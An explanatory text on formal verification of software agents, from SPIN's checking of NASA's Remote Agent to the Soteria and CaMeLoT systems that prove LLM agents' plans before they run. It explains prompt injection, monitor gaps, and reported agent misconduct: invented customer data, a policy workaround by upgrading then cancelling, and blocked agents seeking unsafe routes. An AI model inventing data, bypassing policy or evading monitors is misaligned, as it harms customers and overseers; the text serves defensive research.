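| 4 | The daemon goes to sleep. | 8 | 7 |

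After step 4, the task that takes pictures keeps running even though the camera isn't working. The daemon would find the mismatch if another event woke it, so the abort requirement fails on runs where no further event occurs.

The counter catches any event that arrives while the daemon is comparing the table with the database, but not one that arrives after it compares the counts but before it goes to sleep. The loop fails Owicki's test for interference at the same point, because the daemon may safely go to sleep only if the counts are still equal, and another process can make them unequal. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another process. This is the same remedy as making the check and the subtraction in a bank transfer one indivisible step.

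The Remote Agent's programmers accepted the errors as real and said in 1997 that they would probably not have found them any other way. The flight later provided some evidence for that opinion.

### The deadlock in flight

Model checking was only a feasibility study, but the Remote Agent qualified for flight through testing. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe a pyramid of tests, in which the team ran hundreds of scenarios on cheap machines with simulated spacecraft, and ran only the expected scenarios and a few safety tests on flight computers connected to spare flight hardware. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that developers and testers filed 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, 100 of them about the executive.

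The Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. At about 7 a.m. the next day, the operators saw that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy, but the executive had stopped executing the plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives achieved. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section.

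Two threads, which are processes that share memory, took turns in this part of the executive. Each waited for a signal from the other, did its work, and sent a signal back. Like the daemon, the first thread compared event counts before going to sleep. In flight, events took this course:

1. The first thread compared the counts and found no new event.
2. Before it could go to sleep, the second thread sent its signal, which had no effect.
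3. The second thread went to sleep until the first thread should reply.
4. The first thread went to sleep until the second thread should send a signal, which it had already done.

Each thread was now waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This deadlock was worse than the daemon's error, because the daemon would wake at the next event of any kind.

This error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system testing on the flight testbed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Nayak and colleagues report that the two threads had also raced thousands of times on ground computers without going wrong. A tester chooses the inputs but does not control when the scheduler switches from one thread to another. As Pecheur points out, the same test can therefore give different results.

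The planner had a different kind of fault, which careful testing was better at finding. Some faults depended on a particular combination of three values, such as the length of a turn and the time to the next round of pictures, and tests that covered every pair of values had missed them. The team then worked out 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, ran 88 tests at or around those moments, and found two more bugs. They could do this because a tester can choose when a plan starts. To find the deadlock this way, they would have had to make the scheduler switch threads between the comparison and the sleep. SPIN checks that switch automatically, however unlikely it is in practice.

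The team soon had a patch for the missing critical section, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it to the spacecraft. The patch had had too little testing, and experience on the ground suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur during a shorter, six-hour run. The runs on the ground had failed to reveal the error, but thousands of good runs are fair evidence that a fault is rare. The deadlock did not recur, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives on Friday 21 May.

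During Friday's run, a message about the state of the ion engine went missing between the spacecraft's ordinary software and the Remote Agent, so the Remote Agent's record of the engine no longer matched the engine. The mismatch happened to be harmless, but a proof of both 1997 requirements would not have ruled it out. The abort requirement compares the lock table with the database. The match between the database and the spacecraft is a trusted assumption, like the match between the table of files and the disk in a deletion certificate.

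Bernard and colleagues concluded that they could have checked the Remote Agent's general machinery, including the executive, more thoroughly. With limited resources, they had designed their formal tests to check the descriptions of Deep Space 1 that the Remote Agent reasoned with, and these tests exercised the machinery only as a side effect. They considered this strategy reasonable because code that has gone unchanged through years of varied use is likely to be robust, but they added that newer code can't be assumed to be. They recommended using formal methods on the general machinery, especially where it runs several processes at once. This work is expensive, but many missions can share the cost because the machinery stays the same between them.

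### A weekend with Java PathFinder

Much of the effort in 1997 had gone into rewriting Lisp as PROMELA by hand. The Ames researchers therefore built Java PathFinder, a program that translates Java code into PROMELA so that SPIN can check it. They chose Java because they doubted that NASA would keep using Lisp.

After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error without saying where it was. The group split in two. Starting on Friday afternoon, one half read the code of one subsystem and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Lowry gives the subsystem's size as 10,000 lines in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. On Saturday, the first half passed the suspicious lines to the second half without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the second half had written a small Java model,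 and SPIN had found a deadlock in it, the same one that had occurred in flight. The group didn't need to write a temporal formula because SPIN checks for deadlocks by default.

In the Java model, waiting for an event and signalling an event are each safe on their own, because protected code lets only one thread at a time do either. The error arises because the thread compares the counts outside that protected code, just before the call that starts the wait.

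The weekend's work is weaker evidence for model checking than the 1997 study. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both halves also recognised the pattern from the daemon, and Havelund and colleagues say this greatly narrowed the search. Human readers therefore identified the likely sequence of steps, and SPIN confirmed that it could occur. The group also still had to rewrite the Lisp by hand, this time in Java.

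The second version of Java PathFinder no longer translated programs into PROMELA. It runs the compiled Java program on its own virtual machine and records the states it has visited. Lowry reports that this and other improvements raised the amount of code one person could analyse in a day from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. The tool later became the basis for a checker of agent programs. Dennis, Fisher and Webster connected that checker to SPIN in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013).

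### What an informal abstraction can hide

The 1997 study did not prevent the deadlock because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. Havelund and colleagues also had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive, because they aimed to evaluate the method. Their results covered the lock-table operations in one version of the program. Adding a critical section would have repaired the daemon, but it would not have protected other loops later written in the same way.

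Even for the operations in the model, a search without counterexamples would not have proved the Lisp code correct. The researchers used their judgement to decide what to leave out, before they knew which requirements they would check. They did not prove that every error in the Lisp code would also appear in the model, and they say that they may have left some out. Every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp code, so there were no false alarms, but this does not show how many errors were missing from the model.

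The 1999 Java model contains a small example of the risk. An event counter that can grow forever would give the model infinitely many states, so the researchers made it count 0, 1, 2 and then restart from 0. Suppose a thread stores the count 0 and three events then arrive. In the real program the counter is now 3, so the thread detects the change and continues, but in the model it is back at 0, so the thread goes to sleep. The thread in the model therefore misses a signal that it would catch in the real program, and the model lacks the run in which the thread responds to three events at once. SPIN could not find an error that appeared only on that run. The flight deadlock needs only one missed signal, so the shortened counter did not cause that result.

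The Ames group also built a tool that simplifies Java programs more safely. The user specifies which facts matter, and the tool replaces the numbers with those facts. The loop depends only on whether the thread's saved count equals the event counter, so one true-or-false value can replace the two growing numbers. If the counts were equal before an event, they differ after it. If they already differed, that value alone does not determine whether they are equal now, so the simplified program allows both possibilities. Other facts, such as which count is larger, can narrow this down. An automatic theorem prover works out these updates.

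The simplified program can do everything the original can do, and perhaps more, so if SPIN finds no violation in it, the original has none either. But a violation SPIN does find may be a false alarm, caused by behavior that the original doesn't have. If the user chooses the facts badly, there may be too many false alarms for the result to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the original Java program, which the group had written by hand from the Lisp code that flew.

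## An airline service agent whose plans are proved before they run

Before SPIN could check the Remote Agent, people had to spend weeks rewriting its Lisp code as a model. A language model can avoid this translation by writing its plan directly in a language that a verifier accepts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. When a customer makes a request, a language model writes a plan, and a verifier tries to prove that every way of carrying out the plan obeys the company's rules. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. The agent starts on the plan only after the proof succeeds, and a runtime monitor checks each call before it runs.

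Much of the testing took place in a simulated airline from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of bookings. In the original version, *τ-bench* (2024), the policy lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, restricts cancellation after that, and rules it out once they have flown part of the trip. The booking software doesn't enforce these rules, so if the agent cancels a partly flown trip, the cancellation goes through.

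### A plan with a check missing

Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. For this example, He and colleagues reduce the policy to two rules. Before cancelling, the agent must verify that the customer has not flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The planner proposes this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | call Get-Resv to fetch the reservation's record | CHECK_AGE |
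| CHECK_AGE | call Hours-Diff to compute hrs, the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | call Cancel-Resv | DONE |

The plan is a transition system with two end states, DONE and NOT_PERMITTED. A guard is the condition on a branch, such as hrs ≤ 24. The plan never calls No-Flown, the tool that returns true if the customer has flown none of the flights.

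Ordinary tests could easily miss this. Most people who cancel within a day of booking haven't flown yet, and for them the plan gives the right result. It goes wrong for someone who books in the morning, flies out at noon and cancels in the evening.

Each tool has a contract. Cancel-Resv, for example, must return a record whose status is "cancelled". The plan has a contract too. If it starts with a valid reservation ID, it must end with the reservation cancelled or, if the rules forbid cancellation, unchanged.

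### Facts carried from step to step

The verifier works through the plan from the beginning and keeps a formula, Σ, that describes everything known at each state. After LOOKUP, Σ contains the postcondition of Get-Resv. CHECK_AGE adds the postcondition of Hours-Diff. The branch to DO_CANCEL adds hrs ≤ 24, and the branch to NOT_PERMITTED adds hrs > 24. Where two branches meet again, the verifier joins their formulas with "or", because the agent may have taken either branch.

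Working forwards is sound here, unlike in the naive version of the assignment axiom, because Soteria gives each new value a new name.

With these facts, the verifier can check the tool contracts. If the plan calls a tool with precondition P on a branch with guard g, the verification condition is

Σ and g ⇒ P

The verifier also checks that the plan cannot get stuck. Σ must be satisfiable at every state before the end, since no run could reach a state where it isn't. Wherever the plan branches, Σ must also imply that at least one guard is true. Here the guards are hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24, which cover every case. If the planner had written hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent with no permitted step, and the verifier would reject the plan.

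### The condition that Dafny cannot prove

The rule about flown flights concerns the order of calls. He and colleagues write it as a formula over the trace, which is the list of all the agent's calls with their arguments and results. For every call c to Cancel-Resv, there must be a call c′ to No-Flown such that

- c′ came before c;
- c′ was about the same reservation as c;
- c′ returned true.

The plan's own variables do not record which calls the agent has made, so Soteria adds a "ghost state", a set of variables that exist only in the proof. One is a counter that increases by 1 after every action. Each tool that the rules mention also has a log, which records the counter's value, the arguments and the result for every call to that tool.

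A further ghost variable records which tools' results each plan variable depends on. A rule can then require that the amount of a refund come from the reservation's record, so that the model can't invent it. The rule checks only that the amount depends on the record, so a refund of twice the ticket price would also satisfy it. He and colleagues give this rule as an illustration, but the 24 formulas they used for the airline state such links as plain equalities.

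Let C be the log for Cancel-Resv and N the log for No-Flown, with |C| and |N| for the number of entries in each. At every end state, the verifier must prove this:

for every i with 0 ≤ i < |C|, there is a j with 0 ≤ j < |N| such that N[j].step < C[i].step, N[j].rid = C[i].rid and N[j].result = true

Here rid is the reservation ID. On the route to DONE, the plan calls Get-Resv at step 0, Hours-Diff at step 1 and Cancel-Resv at step 2, so C has one entry and N has none. For i = 0, the formula requires a whole number j that is at least 0 and less than 0. No such number exists, so the condition is false for every reservation. On the route to NOT_PERMITTED, C is empty and the condition holds trivially.

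Soteria passes these conditions to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. Dafny reports an error at DONE, so Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has accessed the database. Soteria also reports to the planner which rule failed.

### Why the repaired plan passes

The repaired plan adds a state, CHECK_FLOWN, between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE. In this state, the agent calls No-Flown and stores the result as ok. For the proof to succeed, the plan must continue towards the cancellation only if ok is true, and go to NOT_PERMITTED otherwise.

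On the route to DONE, No-Flown now runs at step 1 and Cancel-Resv at step 3. For i = 0, we choose j = 0 and check the three parts of the condition. The order is right because 1 < 3. Both calls use the variable rid, which no step changes, so they concern the same reservation. The result is true because the guard has added "ok = true" to Σ. The proof never uses the value of rid, so it covers every reservation in the database.

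Without the guard, the plan would call No-Flown and then cancel regardless of the answer. Σ would allow ok to be false, so Dafny would reject that plan too.

However, the formula doesn't limit the time between the check and the cancellation. If No-Flown returns true and the customer's flight then leaves during the conversation, the agent can still cancel without breaking the rule. This is the same gap as in the file deletion, and the same remedies would close it, but here the rule itself permits the gap.

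### Sub-plans as reusable contracts

Many requests combine standard procedures. "Cancel my reservation and refund me" needs a cancellation and a refund, and a planner that writes out every step of both has many chances to make a mistake. Soteria therefore has a library of sub-plans, each already proved to meet its own contract. A larger plan uses a sub-plan as if it were a tool. The verifier proves that the sub-plan's precondition holds when the plan invokes it, then assumes its postcondition without rechecking its steps. The larger plan must also handle the case where the sub-plan ends with a refusal.

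He and colleagues compared planning with and without the library of sub-plans on the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. The median plan had 8 states with the library and 11 without it. Within the retry budget, 65 of 68 plans written with the library passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 written without it. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% without the library to 48.5% with it. Without the library, the planner often broke the same rule on repeated attempts because a correct plan would have needed a different design. Most of the failures that remained with the library were syntax errors, which are easier to fix.

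To prove a larger plan, the verifier needs contracts for the sub-plans that are detailed enough. When a rule links a call in one sub-plan to a call in another, the verifier can use that link only if the contracts include it.

### What the proof takes on trust

The proof depends on three assumptions:

- every tool's output meets its postcondition whenever its input meets the precondition;
- every step that the plan leaves to a language model produces a result that meets a stated condition;
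- the plan contains no loops.

Soteria checks the postcondition after every tool call and stops if it is false, because the proof assumed it would hold, but by then the tool has already acted. The contracts also cover only inputs and outputs, so they have no frame condition stating what a call must leave unchanged in the database. A faulty Cancel-Resv that returned the right record but also deleted another passenger's booking would meet its contract.

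The agent leaves some steps to a language model, such as choosing flights from a list of search results. The model must select at least one flight, and each selected flight must have enough seats. Soteria checks this condition at run time. If the check fails, Soteria lets the model retry a limited number of times before halting. The condition doesn't cover whether the customer would want those flights.

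Soteria enforces the ban on loops by rejecting any plan that returns to an earlier state. Without loops, nobody has to supply invariants, but a plan also can't have the agent keep trying later dates until it finds a free seat.

Some plans run without a complete proof. If the planner uses up its retries, Soteria continues with the best partly proved plan and warns the agent which rules remain unproved. Dafny has ten seconds for each state, so it may run out of time before proving a correct plan.

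### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 online shopping tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and on 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with many tools. Those 43 tasks involve files, documents and the command line. The rules consisted of 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model drafted them and people checked them, which took a few hours per benchmark.

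There were four baselines. In one, the model had only the written policy in its instructions. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call before it runs. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts are runtime monitors with formal rules. The table compares Soteria with the best baseline for each model, giving the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, then the percentage completed whether or not they broke a rule.

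| Benchmark | Model | Soteria | Best baseline, no violations | Best baseline, all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 58.0 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 35.1 | 20.2 | 28.1 |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
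| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1 | 31.6 | 38.6 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 20.9 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 30.2 |

Soteria broke no rule in any of the twelve settings, which He and colleagues call 100% conformance. The baselines avoided violations in 41.9% to 93.0% of tasks.

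The last column matters because it doesn't depend on the rules that He and colleagues wrote. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria completed at least as many tasks as any baseline, even when violations did not count against the baselines. The biggest gain was for Opus on the retail tasks. Without guardrails, Opus made the expected change to the database in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human instead. In one of these, it identified the customer, the order and the product in eleven calls, then transferred the customer without making the exchange. With Soteria, it always made the change, because the plan specified which tool to call and when. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have hurt the baselines more than an agent with a written plan.

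Soteria did less well on Toolathlon. Without guardrails, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks and broke no rule in 5 of them. With Soteria, it completed 8. Haiku completed 7 tasks without guardrails and 4 with Soteria. Many of the Toolathlon rules are precautions, such as listing a folder before writing a file or reading a file back after writing it. A user might well prefer 13 completed tasks to 8, unless the agent could overwrite their data.

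Most of these results come from a single run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 46.3–55.3% and 45.5–50.5%. For this model, Soteria's advantage over a good runtime monitor may be small.

Soteria also costs more on airline tasks, because the planner writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 without guardrails. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and Soteria was cheaper there, at $0.43 against $0.97.

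### Where the zero comes from

He and colleagues also tested Soteria on the 50 airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. The table shows the number of rule violations and the percentage of tasks completed without a violation.

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44 | 27 | 32 |
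| + plan verification | 10 | 46 | 24 | 32 |
| + sub-plans | 12 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| + runtime monitor | 0 | 60 | 0 | 62 |

Plan verification alone removed only three violations for each model. A proof about a plan applies to an agent only if the agent follows the plan. In these tests, Soteria showed the model a flowchart of the remaining steps, but the model could still call any tool. In the comparison of sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so most of the 12 violations that GPT-5.4-mini committed with sub-plans probably came from not following a proved plan.

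Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks every call not in the plan. In He and colleagues' example, the model tries to cancel at CHECK_FLOWN. Soteria blocks the call, the model calls No-Flown, and the cancellation goes ahead after the remaining checks. Strict mode allows only fully proved plans, and it would block even a harmless extra lookup that the customer asked for.

The runtime monitor brought the violations down to zero. Before each call, it adds the call to the trace, evaluates the formulas, and blocks the call if any formula would become false. The scoring uses the same formulas on the same kind of trace. For the airline and the shop, where every formula concerns what must be true before or during a call, 100% conformance is therefore close to guaranteed if the monitor works as designed, and a monitor that blocked every call would also reach it. The score is evidence that the monitor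 has no serious bugs, but not that the agent behaved well in ways the formulas don't cover.

Blocking calls cannot enforce a rule such as "read the file back after writing it", because the agent breaks the rule by omitting a call. For such rules, Soteria proves that every successful route through the plan includes the later call, and checks at the end of the task that the agent made it. Perfect conformance on Toolathlon is therefore a slightly stronger result, at least for the two formulas of this kind.

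The ablation does not include the monitor without a plan, so it cannot show how much the plan contributes to the final success. AgentSpec is the closest comparison because He and colleagues translated their own rules into its format, but it still allowed some violations.

The rules also changed during the evaluation. He and his colleagues report that they corrected incorrect formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve the rules, but it means the final score was measured on the same tasks used to adjust them. On new requests, the monitor would enforce the formulas just as strictly, but they might have more gaps.

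Comparing the airline formulas with the written policy reveals several gaps:

- *τ-bench* lets an economy passenger with insurance cancel after 24 hours only if "the condition is met", but the formula only requires the passenger to have insurance.
- Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formulas accept either amount in either case.
- If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human, according to the wording in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). The formulas restrict when the agent may make a transfer but never require one.

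An agent could overpay every customer with a delayed flight and still have 100% conformance.

People can also disagree about what the policy allows. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since customers can always cancel business tickets. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But *PolicyBank* (2026), which adapts the same task, lists the upgrade as part of the expected solution. He and colleagues' formulas would also allow it, as long as the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

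### Blocking actions without a proved plan

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on the original τ-bench, in which a verifier could block forbidden actions. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks in three setups. In the first, the model called tools directly. In the second, it planned and then checked each action with a verifier that had only general guidance. In the third, the verifier also had the policy's rules. The planner, agent and verifier were the same language model with different instructions, so no step involved a proof. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in a row the last version went ahead anyway. With three runs per task in each setup, there were 2,970 episodes.

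Sah and colleagues counted three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and inventing identifiers or other data. In the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden actions. Yet very few tasks ended in success without a violation:

| Model and domain | Safe success without verifier (%) | Safe success with policy verifier (%) | All successes with policy verifier (%) |
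|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and describe this as the most consequential result from any single study. They conclude that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. They also list the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, but give it their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study and nobody has replicated the figures.

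Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and was never lower with one, so the table doesn't support the claim that enforcement reduces safe success. A rejection also made little difference to whether the agent completed the task. Episodes with a rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, against 21.3% for episodes with neither. The verifier and planner together at least doubled the number of tokens used.

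The main problem was invented data, which occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. In one example, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the software accepted this as identification. That agent had no verifier, so it did not make up the name because of blocked actions. A verifier would probably not have helped, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for data. This may explain why the same model still committed violations in almost every retail episode even though 94.1% of its forbidden actions were intercepted.

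Soteria's plans address part of this. After a block, the agent has a plan that shows the next step. Sah and colleagues, by contrast, found 28 episodes in which the agent failed to satisfy the verifier three times in a row. Soteria's monitor also doesn't let an action through after a third failed attempt. Its formulas require the agent to look up a reservation before changing it. They also let the agent open only orders listed in a customer profile it has already read, so an invented order number would fail.

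The name John Doe would still pass Soteria's checks for the shop. The formulas require the agent to search for the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before it changes anything. They don't require that these details come from the customer, because the trace contains tool calls and not the conversation. For the same reason, none of the 24 airline formulas covers *τ²-Bench*'s rule that the customer must explicitly say "yes" before the agent changes a booking. Sah and colleagues counted missing consent as a violation and used much weaker models, so their figures of under 5% are not comparable with Soteria's 88%.

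He and colleagues could add the customer's messages to the trace and write a formula for consent. A program would then have to decide whether an ambiguous reply, such as "fine, I suppose", counts as consent.

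## A security agent whose plans are model-checked

Soteria's planner writes each plan in a format designed for the verifier. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from plans in Python instead. Its software translates each plan into a transition system, which a model checker searches before the agent calls any tool. A program can do this translation because the plans are short and use only part of Python, whereas building the Remote Agent study's model by hand took about 12 person-weeks.

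CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. Instructions hidden in a message therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but they can change a value. If a message falsely claims that Bob has a new address, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the interpreter will send the email meant for Bob to the attacker.

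An address looks the same whoever supplied it, so the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys several defences that track the origin of data in this way.

A CaMeL policy checks one call at a time, just before it runs, so it has no natural way to require a later action, such as closing a ticket that the agent has opened. It can also detect problems late. Suppose an agent has to analyse a security alert and then disconnect a computer from the network, and disconnecting requires approval. If the plan contains no approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the disconnect call, after the agent has finished the analysis.

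### From Python to a transition system

CaMeLoT creates one or more states for each part of the plan:

- A tool call becomes a state that records the tool, its arguments and the variable that receives the result. If one call is nested inside another, the inner call comes first.
- A calculation without a tool call becomes a state that records which variables it sets.
- A branch becomes a state where the paths split, one state for each side, and a state where they meet again. The model omits the condition, so a run may take either side.
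- A loop becomes an entry, a body and an exit. After each round, a run may either repeat the body or leave.

Each tool has a true-or-false variable, called a history flag, that records whether the plan has called the tool yet. Once a flag becomes true it stays true, so a formula can refer to past calls.

Each value also has one of four origins. From most to least trustworthy, these are constants in the plan, the user's request, outside tools and the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trustworthy origin among them. CaMeLoT calls an argument tainted if it comes from an untrusted tool or the quarantined model, or if nobody can know before the run whether to trust it.

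The model checker is nuXmv. *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker*, by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, describes it as the successor to the open-source checker NuSMV. Engineers have used nuXmv on railway signalling and in projects for the European Space Agency. It is symbolic, meaning that it can represent a set of states with one formula instead of listing them. This helps because each optional call to a different tool can double the number of combinations of history flags, so ten such calls in a row can produce 1,024 combinations.

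*nuXmv model checking* (Magnago, 2020) shows how to write a program in nuXmv's language. A variable called the program counter holds the current line, and rules determine the next line and the next value of every other variable. CaMeLoT generates these rules from the plan.

### A message to an address from untrusted text

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the method with a plan that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends him the text "Meeting at 3pm". It has five states:

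| State | Tool call | What the model records |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | no tool called yet |
| s₀ | read_channel_messages | the messages come from an untrusted source |
| s₁ | query_ai_assistant | the address comes from the quarantined model |
| s₂ | send_direct_message | the recipient is tainted |
| done | none | the plan has ended |

The policy requires that the agent never send a direct message to a recipient from an untrusted source:

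AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

In s₂, the left side is true and the right side is false, so the property fails. The plan has no branches, so its only run is also the counterexample: start, s₀, s₁, s₂. nuXmv's trace reaches the faulty state at its sixth entry rather than its fourth, so the generated model evidently has steps that the five-state diagram omits.

CaMeLoT turns the trace into a prompt for the privileged model. The prompt contains the violated property, a simplified description of the path and general instructions for repair. The privileged model then writes a new plan, and nuXmv checks it. This repeats until a plan passes or CaMeLoT reaches the repair limit.

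Nikolaou and colleagues don't print a repaired version of this plan, but it would have to take Bob's address from the user's request or from a tool trusted under the policy, such as a company directory. If neither contains the address, no plan for this task can pass. Asking the quarantined model again, or copying its answer into another variable, wouldn't help, because the address would still have the same origin.

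CaMeLoT rejects the original plan because the attacker could have chosen the address in the channel, and nobody can tell before the run whether that has happened. The address may well be correct, in which case the plan would have done no harm.

### How far the check agrees with CaMeL

In their first experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues measured how much of CaMeL's work they could do before the run by trying to rewrite its policies as CTL formulas. For example, the Python function that blocks a password change unless the new password comes from a trusted source became AG(call_update_password ⇒ password_trusted). They could fully express 22 of the 28 policies. The other six depend at least partly on facts that exist only during the run.

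They then ran both systems on the 97 user tasks of *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for prompt injection with four simulated settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. The researchers switched off plan repair, except for one attempt when a plan used a Python operation that CaMeLoT doesn't support. When a system allowed a plan, the task passed if the plan did what the user wanted and failed otherwise.

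| Outcome | Slack | Banking | Travel | Workspace | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 6 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 42 |
| Both failed | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Both blocked | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT passed | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Excluding the 22 failures, the systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks. In nine of the 16 disagreements, CaMeL blocked a plan that CaMeLoT had accepted, mostly because of run-time facts such as who could read a document. CaMeLoT was stricter in the other seven, six of which were in the Workspace setting. There, it could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for the output of only one tool in 14, so it probably treated safe values as tainted.

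CaMeLoT is meant to run alongside CaMeL, so a plan must satisfy both. On these figures, CaMeL alone completes 49 tasks and the combination completes 42. Plan repair might recover some of the seven lost tasks, but this experiment did not test that.

AgentDojo has 629 security test cases, but these runs contained no prompt injections, so no attacker had interfered with any of the 17 tasks that both systems blocked. The experiment therefore measures how often the two systems agree and how much they hinder honest users, not how many attacks CaMeLoT stops.

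### Seven rules for a security operations centre

The second experiment concerned rules that CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues imagined an agent that reads alerts, investigates them, and then closes each case or passes it to the incident response team. The agent can also isolate a computer, which cuts it off from the network. They wrote seven rules, given here with shortened names:

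| Rule | Description | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Confirm the host before isolating it | A[¬isolate U confirm_called] |
| S2 | Human approval before strong action | AG((isolate ∨ block_ip ∨ disable_account) ⇒ request_approval_called) |
| S3 | Isolation must occur | AF(isolate) |
| S4 | Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| S5 | No isolation right after scanning attachments | AG(scan ⇒ AX ¬isolate) |
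| S6 | Open a ticket before strong action | AG((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) ⇒ create_ticket_called) |
| S7 | Do not block an IP address of untrusted origin | AG(block_ip ⇒ ¬ip_tainted) |

The researchers wrote one safe plan with eight calls and one unsafe variant for each of the seven rules. For comparison, they built a simplified CaMeL that tracked only whether values were tainted. CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and caught all seven unsafe ones, while the simplified CaMeL caught only the violation of S7. They expected this result because they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

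In a second part, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans in response to requests meant to produce either good or bad plans. One request meant to produce a bad plan told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four tests, and the simplified CaMeL caught none.

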